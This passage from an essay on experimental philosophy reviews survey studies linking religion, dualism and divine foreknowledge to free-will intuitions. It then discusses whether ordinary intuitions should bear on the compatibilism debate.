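The first prediction was correct. Scores for dualism and free will correlated at 0.40 in the first study and 0.29 in the second, so either score could account for about 16% and 8% of the variation in the other. The second prediction failed. In the first study, people who chose the compatibilist definition averaged 5.13 out of 7 for dualism and those who chose the incompatibilist one averaged 4.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second study the averages were 5.24 and 4.67, a statistically significant difference.

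The first half of the third prediction held, since Christians were much more dualist than atheists, averaging about 5.6 and 3.6 in both studies. The second half is about the definitions, and the next table shows, from the paper's counts, how many people chose the compatibilist one, with 95% intervals for the difference.

| | Christians | Everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for the first study | 37 of 95 (39%) | 22 of 92 (24%) | 15 points (2 to 28) |
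| Table for the second study | 22 of 85 (26%) | 16 of 101 (16%) | 10 points (−2 to 22) |
| Both together | 59 of 180 (33%) | 38 of 193 (20%) | 13 points (4 to 22) |

Christians chose the compatibilist definition more often in both studies, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Yet the paper states that Christians in the first study were significantly more likely than others to be incompatibilists.

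The mistake seems to come from how the researchers read a chi-squared test. This test compares the number of people observed in each group, O, with the number E that we would expect if religion made no difference:

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

In the first study's table, 59 of 187 people chose the compatibilist definition, so we would expect 95 × 59/187 ≈ 30 of the 95 Christians to choose it if religion made no difference, but 37 did. The total, χ² = 12.56, is statistically significant, but this shows only that the five religious categories differ somewhere, not which group is more incompatibilist. The largest contribution comes from the 12 people who chose "other" as their religion, 7 of whom preferred the compatibilist definition. Murray and colleagues observe that more Christians than expected were compatibilists, which contradicts their statement about the test. In the abstract, they write more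 cautiously that being a Christian did not significantly predict which definition people preferred.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many people chose the compatibilist definition. The text gives 39 for the first study and 59 for the second, but the tables about religion give 59 for the first and 38 for the second. The tests comparing dualism scores fit the numbers in the text, so the paper probably swaps the two studies' tables. The researchers have posted their data online, so this should be easy to check. Correcting the swap would not affect the combined figures or the conclusion about Christians, who are more compatibilist in both tables.

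These counts may also help explain why the second prediction failed. Christians were more dualist than others and chose the compatibilist definition more often. The averages for each religious group suggest that this could account for roughly half of the difference in dualism between compatibilists and incompatibilists.

Most Christians still preferred the incompatibilist definition, as did most people in nearly every other group. Atheists chose it especially often (51 of 60 across the two studies). The definition's popularity among non-Christians is a more serious problem for the hypothesis than the difference between Christians and others, which is fairly small and comes from online samples that tend to be less religious than the American public.

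In *Religiosity, Religious Commitment, and Free Will*, Lewis and Hardy (2021) found that religious students endorsed free will and determinism more strongly than students with no religion, but endorsed libertarianism less strongly. They suggest that religious people believe in free will but also think that God's will determines the future. In a related thesis on 170 college students, *Religious Beliefs as They Relate to Beliefs about Free Will*, Lewis notes that earlier research had found a slight tendency for religious people to believe less in determinism. The result seems to depend on how a questionnaire defines determinism, since a person could believe that God has settled the future but deny that physical causes have.

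### Dualism in the United States and Singapore

If Christianity encouraged libertarian views by teaching about souls, we might expect the connection between dualism and free will to be weaker where fewer people are Christian. *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, by Wisniewski and colleagues, surveyed 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore, where Christians are a minority. The samples closely matched each country's population aged 18 to 64 in age and sex. The researchers split each sample in half and reported only the relationships they found in both halves.

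| | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in free will | 82% | 85% |
| Believe in dualism | 76% | 88% |
| Believe in determinism | 31% | 59% |
| Agree that people without immaterial souls would lack free will | 77% | 83% |
| Variation in free will belief that dualism accounts for | 10% | 26% |
| Variation in free will belief that determinism accounts for | 2% | 18% |

In both the United States and Singapore, dualism predicted belief in free will better than belief in determinism did. The researchers suggest that religious convictions may explain the link with dualism, but they did not ask about religion. If they do, the religion need not be Christianity, because both dualism and its link with belief in free will were stronger in Singapore. People in Singapore were also slightly more likely than Americans to agree with the incompatibilist definition of free will (83% versus 77%).

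These results do not show that people think free will requires a soul in the philosophers' sense. The dualism questions include statements that the mind cannot simply be reduced to the brain, which many people who do not believe in souls would accept. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether belief in free will is associated with belief in souls or only with rejecting that reduction. They also cite two earlier studies, one by Monroe and Malle and one by Nahmias, that found no evidence that people think free will requires a soul.

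Dualism could also affect how people understand determinism. In the American sample, stronger belief in determinism went with weaker belief in free will among the least dualist people, but with stronger belief in free will among the most dualist. Perhaps strong dualists think that determinism applies only to the physical world and not to the soul. They might then call a person in a determined world free, and look like compatibilists, while believing that the person's soul could have chosen differently. This would be a form of intrusion, since the stories in these experiments usually say that earlier events cause decisions as well as physical events. Wisniewski and colleagues used no such stories, so we cannot tell from their data how many dualists reason this way.

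### Judgments about God's foreknowledge

The conjecture in the 2005 footnote assumes that religious people have reconciled free will with God's foreknowledge. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether the two are compatible. In 1965 Nelson Pike gave an influential argument that they are not.

1. God believed in the past that Paul would not mow his lawn next Saturday.
2. Nobody can now do anything about the past, including what God believed.
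3. God cannot be wrong, so if God believed this, Paul will not mow.
4. Therefore Paul cannot mow his lawn next Saturday.
5. If free will requires the ability to do otherwise, Paul does not freely refrain from mowing.

The argument resembles van Inwagen's, but God's belief replaces the distant past and the laws of physics. Premise 3 depends on God being infallible. *Does God know our future sins*, a study of how far Christians and Muslims believe in divine foreknowledge, stresses that foreknowledge threatens freedom only because God could not have been wrong.

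One reply, which goes back to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, restricts premise 2. If a doorbell rings at seven, nothing that happens later can affect that. But whether it rang two hours before someone started typing depends on whether someone starts typing at nine. Ockham's followers say that God's past belief about Paul is like the second fact, because it concerns what Paul will do. Plantinga imagined that ants moved into Paul's garden last week because God, wanting to protect them, knew that Paul would not mow. The ants' arrival seems as firmly in the past as the bell's ringing, yet it depends on Paul's future choice. Dependence theorists conclude that the only fixed facts about the past are those that do not depend on the future.

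Lim, Nichols and Wagoner (2025), in *The presumption of compatibilism*, tested which of these views ordinary people find natural. They gave participants in the United States, India and South Korea three stories set in a universe where God knows the future and is never wrong. One was Plantinga's story about the ants. In another, a man decides whether to take one box or two, and what the boxes contain depends on what God knew he would take. In the third, a man dies of a heart attack at 11 p.m. His son, who does not know this, wakes at 3 a.m. and considers praying for him. God already knew that the son would not pray, and would have prevented the death if he had known that the son would pray.

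Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the son will freely choose not to pray and whether he has the ability to pray. Those who agreed that he is able to pray also rated what would have been different in the past if he did pray. The table gives the average ratings of people who passed the comprehension checks, and the midpoint of the scale is 3.5.

| | Passed the checks | Freely chooses not to pray | Is able to pray | Father would not have died | God would have known he would pray |
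|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 127 of 154 | 4.64 | 4.97 | 4.71 | 5.35 |
| India | 103 of 141 | 4.63 | 4.90 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| South Korea | 231 of 338 | 4.33 | 4.92 | 4.21 | 3.90 |

Most people in all three countries thought the son was free and could have prayed, and the answers about the other two stories were similar. On average, people also accepted that the father would not have died if the son had prayed, as dependence theorists would expect. Lim and colleagues conclude that ordinary people are compatibilists about foreknowledge and that philosophers who disagree should bear the initial burden of proof.

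Wrong answers to a comprehension check weaken the evidence from India and South Korea. The check asked whether God is sometimes wrong in the universe described in the scenario. About half of the Indian participants and more than a third of the Koreans answered incorrectly, and the researchers stopped using the check in those countries because they thought it did not work well outside the United States. Some participants may have misread the question. But any who really thought God could be wrong had not accepted the premise that makes foreknowledge a threat to freedom.

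Foreknowledge also differs from determinism. The stories describe what God knows but not what causes the son's decision, and God knows it partly "because of the choice" the son will make. A libertarian could therefore accept that the son is free and still deny that a determined agent is. These answers show that most people do not see perfect prediction as a threat to freedom, which supports the criticism that Jeremy's story may measure attitudes to prediction rather than to determinism.

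In South Korea, the researchers recruited both Christians and people with no religion. The Christians gave lower ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if they found it easier to reconcile foreknowledge with freedom.

| Average rating | Christians | No religion |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes: acts freely | 4.25 | 4.52 |
| Boxes: could do otherwise | 4.30 | 5.09 |
| Ants: acts freely | 4.19 | 4.65 |
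| Ants: could do otherwise | 4.70 | 5.23 |
| Prayer: acts freely | 4.07 | 4.54 |
| Prayer: could do otherwise | 4.53 | 5.22 |

All these differences except the first are statistically significant. They count against the conjecture that familiarity with God's foreknowledge makes people more comfortable with prediction. They also make it unlikely that compatibilist answers come mainly from Christians defending their doctrine, a possibility Lim and colleagues consider. The results fit Vargas's hypothesis a little better, since Christians were less compatibilist, though they still leaned towards calling the men free.

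Christians also made more mistakes on the comprehension checks, so the two groups may have understood the stories differently even after the researchers excluded people who failed. Denomination might matter too. Presbyterians, whose churches follow Calvin's tradition, are the largest Protestant group in South Korea. A Calvinist might say that the son could not pray if God has ordained that he will not, but still hold him responsible. This would fit the finding that the groups differed more in their ratings of the ability to do otherwise than in their ratings of freedom, but Lim and colleagues did not compare denominations or ask about responsibility.

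American Christians were more compatibilist than others when choosing a definition, but Korean Christians were less compatibilist when judging foreknowledge. The two studies differ in country and question, so it is unclear which explains the contrast. Researchers could find out by asking Christians and non-Christians in each country both questions.

### Religious upbringing

The hypothesis is about where people's intuitions come from, but Murray and colleagues asked only about participants' present religion. In their study, the non-Christians include both an atheist who went to church every week until the age of eighteen and one whose parents never mentioned God. If childhood teaching has a lasting effect, the first may still have the intuitions Christianity gave him, and counting him as a non-Christian would hide part of that effect.

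People also leave religions for reasons that may be connected with free will. Suppose Christian teaching makes most children incompatibilists, and some of them later decide that God's foreknowledge would leave nobody free. If they are more likely to leave the faith, the Christians who remain will be more compatibilist than those who left. Murray and colleagues could then have got their result even if Christianity had caused many of the incompatibilist answers.

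To test this, researchers would need to ask people which religion they grew up with and which they have now. The table shows what two simple versions of the hypothesis predict.

| Raised as a Christian | Christian now | If childhood teaching matters | If present belief matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | More incompatibilist | More incompatibilist |
| Yes | No | More incompatibilist | Less incompatibilist |
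| No | Yes | Less incompatibilist | More incompatibilist |
| No | No | Less incompatibilist | Less incompatibilist |

The second and third rows are the informative ones. Converts are fairly rare, so researchers would have to recruit them deliberately. If 80% of one group and 70% of another preferred the incompatibilist definition, a study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Murray and colleagues had only about 100 non-Christians in each study, too few to compare those who had left Christianity with those who had never belonged to it.

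The survey should also record people's denomination and the ages at which they attended church. Denomination matters because some churches teach children that God has chosen in advance whom to save, while others teach them that everybody is free to accept or reject God. It would also help to ask whether people believe that evil exists because God gave us free will. If Vargas's explanation is right, this belief should predict incompatibilist answers better than church attendance does.

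Even a clear difference between people with religious and secular upbringings might have a cause other than religious doctrine. Religious parents may pass on personality traits through their genes, or raise their children differently in other ways. Studies of adopted children can help separate these influences. The John Templeton Foundation describes a study of several hundred families with at least two adolescent children, 55% of whom were adopted before the age of two. Neither genes nor the family environment siblings share had much influence on the children's beliefs about free will.

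This is indirect evidence against a strong effect of religious upbringing. Children raised together usually receive much the same religious teaching, so if that teaching strongly shaped their beliefs, we would expect siblings to hold similar ones. But the study measured beliefs about free will, fate and various kinds of determinism, and siblings might differ in these while agreeing about whether free will and determinism are compatible. Churches may also influence children from secular families through schools, friends and books.

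This last possibility is important because some versions of the hypothesis concern the history of Western culture rather than individual belief. An American atheist has grown up in a society whose laws and stories developed under Christian influence, and may have absorbed a libertarian idea of freedom without ever going to church. Comparing Americans with each other could not reveal an influence they all share. The four-country study is a better test, and it gives this version little support, since most students in India and Hong Kong also gave the incompatibilist answer. However, those students had encountered Western ideas too.

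## Whether ordinary intuitions matter to the philosophical dispute

One reason ordinary intuitions about free will matter is that philosophers repeatedly say they are interested in the concept behind people's everyday claims about moral responsibility, as Weigel (2009) points out in *Experimental Philosophy Is Here to Stay*. A philosopher could object that mathematicians do not survey the public about infinity, but a theory of some other concept of free will might be correct without telling us whether anyone deserves blame.

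Nahmias and colleagues hold that conflict with widespread intuitions counts against a theory of free will and must be outweighed by the theory's other advantages. They do not think a survey could refute a theory, since ordinary people may be mistaken or contradict themselves. In their 2006 paper, they argue that such a conflict would be most damaging to incompatibilism.

### The burden of proof

Their first reason concerns the kind of claim that incompatibilists make. Let D mean that determinism is true and F that someone acts freely. Compatibilists claim that the two are possible together, and incompatibilists deny it:

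compatibilism: ◇(D ∧ F)

incompatibilism: ¬◇(D ∧ F)

Incompatibilism is true only if no possible world has both determinism and freedom, so a single such world would make compatibilism true. Lycan argued that anyone who calls something impossible must give an argument, unless the impossibility is obvious. The definition of determinism refers only to laws of nature and states of the world, so any conflict with freedom is not obvious.

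The second reason is that incompatibilist theories require more of the world than compatibilist theories do. Nahmias and colleagues illustrate this with two philosophers, Hal and Dave. Hal thinks an action is an event caused in the right way by beliefs and desires. Dave agrees, but adds that these beliefs and desires cannot be physical. Dave need not believe that they are non-physical, but he must say that if they are physical, nobody ever acts. He therefore needs a reason for his extra condition. Incompatibilists likewise add the condition that free actions involve indeterminism at the right place in the agent. Sceptics about free will need to defend this condition too, because they use it to argue that nobody is free. If ordinary people shared this idea of freedom, that would be a reason to accept the condition.

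The third reason is that if ordinary people turned out to be incompatibilists, compatibilists could still propose a modest revision to the concept of free will, so that the world is more likely to satisfy it. But if ordinary people turned out to be compatibilists, it is hard to see why anyone should make the concept more demanding.

Van Inwagen has already given the kind of argument for incompatibilism that Lycan asks for, so the remaining dispute is whether his premises need intuitive support. A problem with the third reason is that people sometimes make a concept more demanding because the old standard was unfair. Many people no longer count silence as consent, for example. An incompatibilist could similarly argue that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid, even if most people are willing to. The second reason is harder to answer, because an extra condition does need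 some justification.

Some incompatibilists also need intuitive support to answer P. F. Strawson, who held that attitudes such as resentment and gratitude need no justification from outside our practice of holding each other responsible, and that determinism is irrelevant to them. His son Galen Strawson replied that these attitudes "enshrine the incompatibilist intuition". His reply fails if determinism makes no difference to whom people blame. The experiments partly support his reply, since determinism often reduces judgments of responsibility without eliminating them.

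### Conflicts that people notice only on reflection

An incompatibilist can accept the survey results and say that people have not yet thought hard enough. In 1996 J. A. Cover and John O'Leary-Hawthorne claimed that people quickly stop holding someone responsible once they understand that his action depended on past circumstances beyond his control. But this dependence is explicit in the story about Fred and Barney, and most participants still called the twins free and responsible. Also, if people need an argument to see a conflict between determinism and free will, they are not natural incompatibilists.

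People might also be so attached to responsibility that they avoid seeing what threatens it. Nahmias and colleagues answer that this should not matter if participants have recognised the determinism in the story. Participants who then judge that the agent is unlike themselves, and therefore unfree, express an incompatibilist intuition, while those who judge that he is free, just as they are, express a compatibilist one. This answer is reasonable, but the later studies of intrusion suggest that many participants do not fully accept the determinism.

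Another version of the reply appeals to the experience of choosing. When people deliberate, they may feel that they could choose any of several options even if everything beforehand were exactly the same, which would commit them to indeterminism without their realising it. In 2006, Nahmias and colleagues doubted that this experience is rich or precise enough to conflict with a theory like determinism, and noted that only philosophers had reported it. Deery, Bedke and Nichols later found that most people do describe their choices this way, which seems to weaken that answer. Still, a person may feel that her options are open without thinking that responsibility depends on their being open.

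### Intuitions about premises

Incompatibilists can also say that only intuitions about the premises of their arguments matter. One such premise is the transfer principle, according to which nobody deserves blame or praise for an act that results from processes tracing back to factors beyond their control. Van Inwagen admitted that he believed a closely related principle only because it seemed intuitively right and he could think of no counterexample.

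Sommers (2009), himself a sceptic about moral responsibility, argues in *More Work for Hard Incompatibilism* that these two grounds are much the same, because someone with different intuitions could easily find counterexamples to the principle. A man might feel he is to blame for how his great-grandfather treated slaves, although he could not have prevented it. Anyone who shares his intuition has a reason to reject the principle. The principle also does not seem to be part of what "deserve" means. On one reading of the doctrine of original sin, human beings deserve punishment for what Adam and Eve did, and we can understand this claim even if we find it unjust.

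Since the principle rests on intuition, a conclusion that conflicts with our intuitions counts against it. Sommers takes this point from the sceptic Derk Pereboom, who used it against an argument by Ishtiyaque Haji:

1. An act is morally wrong only if the agent had an obligation not to do it.
2. Nobody has an obligation to do something unless they are able to do it.
3. In a determined world, nobody is able to act differently from how they do act.
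4. Therefore nothing that anyone does in a determined world is wrong.

Pereboom objects that the conclusion is very hard to believe, because it implies that if determinism is true, nothing Hitler did was wrong. He thinks this should make us reconsider the premises. Sommers replies that Pereboom's own conclusion, that Hitler did not deserve blame for anything, is no easier to believe. Pereboom therefore needs to show why we should keep the transfer principle and give up the belief that people can deserve blame.

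Sommers suggests choosing between them by asking which belief is harder to give up, which fits better with our other justified beliefs, which we can explain without assuming it is true, and which is more useful. He expects the comparison to favor the transfer principle. Surveys can help answer the first question, and research on bypassing and intrusion may help answer the third, but neither can settle the whole comparison.

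Nahmias and colleagues consider two responses to intuitions that cannot all be true. Richard Double concluded that there is no fact about which choices are free, and that calling someone responsible only expresses an attitude. Contextualists think that the standards for "free" vary between conversations, so "Jeremy acted freely" might be true in everyday talk and false in a philosophy seminar. Neither response suits incompatibilists, who say that determinism excludes freedom in every context where responsibility is in question. Contextualism suits compatibilists better, because it allows that ordinary claims about freedom could be true in a determined world.

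### Trained judgment and large majorities

Perhaps the intuitions of people who have studied the arguments should count for more. Van Inwagen suggested in 1992 that philosophers should address people who have heard the best arguments on both sides but not reached a firm conclusion. Nahmias and colleagues point out that such people are hard to find outside graduate school. They gave the story about Fred and Barney to an introductory class that had just spent two weeks on free will. Of these students, 83% said the twins acted freely, not significantly different from the 76% of untrained participants who said so. One class cannot show what training does in general, but training does not seem to lead professionals to incompatibilism either, as most philosophers prefer compatibilism.

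Björnsson, in *Experimental philosophy and moral responsibility*, asks whether a majority could be evidence even if each person is only slightly reliable. Suppose that compatibilism and incompatibilism are equally likely at the outset and that each person independently has a probability p of being right. If k out of n people choose one answer, the odds that it is correct are

(p/(1 − p))^(2k − n)

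to 1. If p is only 0.55 and 61 out of 100 people agree, the odds are (0.55/0.45)²² ≈ 83 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, while a slight tendency towards the truth adds up.

This calculation depends on people's answers being independent. If everyone relies on the same piece of evidence, a thousand answers are no better than that evidence. Participants in these studies read the same story and have similar experience of blame and excuses, so Björnsson doubts that their answers are independent enough. He has the same doubt about philosophers, who read the same arguments. If he is right, a majority view among the public or among philosophers is not strong evidence by itself.

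Even with independent answers, the majority could point the wrong way. In one of Björnsson's examples, people would give the incompatibilist answer 75% of the time if incompatibilism were true and 50% of the time if compatibilism were true. If 58 out of 100 people give the incompatibilist answer, this is closer to what we would expect if compatibilism were true. The result favours compatibilism by

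0.5¹⁰⁰ / (0.75⁵⁸ × 0.25⁴²) ≈ 270 to 1

and compatibilism comes out about 99% likely even if incompatibilism was three times as likely beforehand. The percentages are invented, and justifying real ones would require a theory of how people come to make these judgments. Björnsson concludes that surveys are a useful tool but "no shortcut". They can reveal biases, or a strand of ordinary thinking that philosophers have ignored.

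### Testing principles and cases

In 2010 Tamler Sommers argued that experimenters were using the wrong method when they asked people directly whether someone whose actions are determined can be free and responsible. Philosophers mostly defend their answers with principles, such as the transfer principle, and with judgments about cases, such as Frankfurt's story about Jones. Sommers proposed that experiments should test whether ordinary people share these intuitions.

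Pereboom defends incompatibilism by starting with agents whom other people manipulate, moving by steps to an ordinary person in a determined world, and arguing that no step makes a difference to responsibility. Alfred Mele objected that readers may excuse the first agents only because somebody is manipulating them. Pereboom then replaced the manipulators with machines that form in space by chance, and said that the agent still does not seem responsible. An experiment could compare people's judgements about the two versions.

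Direct surveys are still useful despite Sommers's objection, because asking people is a natural way to test Kane's and Ekstrom's claims about common sense. The objection is stronger against using the results to decide whether incompatibilism is true.

A study that predates the proposal shows how such a test could work. In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) tested the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. They also tested Frankfurt's idea that responsibility depends on whether the agent "identifies" with the act, which in their stories meant wanting and endorsing it.

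Bill discovers that his wife is having an affair with their friend Frank. On the flight home from a holiday the three took together, hijackers order Bill to shoot Frank, and he does. In half the versions, Bill had already decided to kill Frank and is glad of the opportunity. In the other half, he had decided to forgive Frank and is horrified. The researchers also varied how much choice Bill has. Under moderate constraint, he faces three distracted hijackers and might be able to resist them. Under high constraint, eight hijackers threaten to kill him, Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses.

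Some philosophers objected that Bill could still refuse at gunpoint, so in a second experiment the researchers added versions in which the hijackers inject him with a "compliance drug" and he watches his own hand fire the pistol. The first experiment had 72 participants and the second 48, all students in philosophy classes. Another 48 students rated how free Bill was to do otherwise in versions that didn't say whether he wanted to kill Frank. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

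| | Moderate constraint | High constraint | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility if Bill wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Responsibility if he does not | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |
| Freedom to do otherwise | 5.21 | 3.08 | 1.98 |

People held Bill more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, but less responsible when he had less choice. Woolfolk and colleagues conclude that ordinary judgments of responsibility may, in some circumstances, agree with compatibilism. The best support comes from the results under high constraint, where participants leaned towards holding Bill responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, although a separate group of students leaned towards saying that he was not free to do otherwise.

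The results for the drug are less favourable to compatibilism. Even when Bill wanted to kill Frank, his average responsibility rating was below the midpoint of 4, so people did not generally consider him responsible. Only about eight people read each version in the second experiment, and the reported effect of wanting to kill Frank is for all three levels of constraint combined. Participants may also have blamed Bill for his wish rather than for the shooting, as Woolfolk and colleagues acknowledge. An incompatibilist could accept blaming him for the wish, because nothing in the story says that earlier events determined it.

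The study avoids having to explain determinism, but people may accept the transfer principle when they read it as a general statement and reject it when they judge a particular person. Researchers would then face the abstract-concrete conflict again.

### Changing the concept

Revisionists think the ordinary concept of free will may need to change. Manuel Vargas has defended such a view. As Nahmias and colleagues describe these theories, we can drop the more demanding parts of the ordinary concept and keep most of the rest. Similarly, "atom" once meant something indivisible, but when physicists split the atom, they kept the word and gave up that part of its meaning.

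A revisionist can agree with incompatibilists about what ordinary people believe and with compatibilists about whether people whose actions are determined can deserve blame. A survey that found an overwhelming incompatibilist majority would therefore not refute revisionism, but it would show how large a change the revisionist is proposing. If most people were already compatibilists, they would have little to revise.

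A sceptic could object that revisionists change the subject, because people want to know whether wrongdoers deserve, in the ordinary sense, to suffer, and redefining "deserve" would not answer that question. Revisionists need to show that the new concept can still serve the important purposes of the old one, such as distinguishing people who act on their own reasons from people who act under compulsion. Even if they do, sceptics may doubt that the new concept could justify punishing people because they deserve it.

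People may be willing to make such a change themselves if they come to believe in determinism, as Roskies and Nichols's experiment about our own world suggests.
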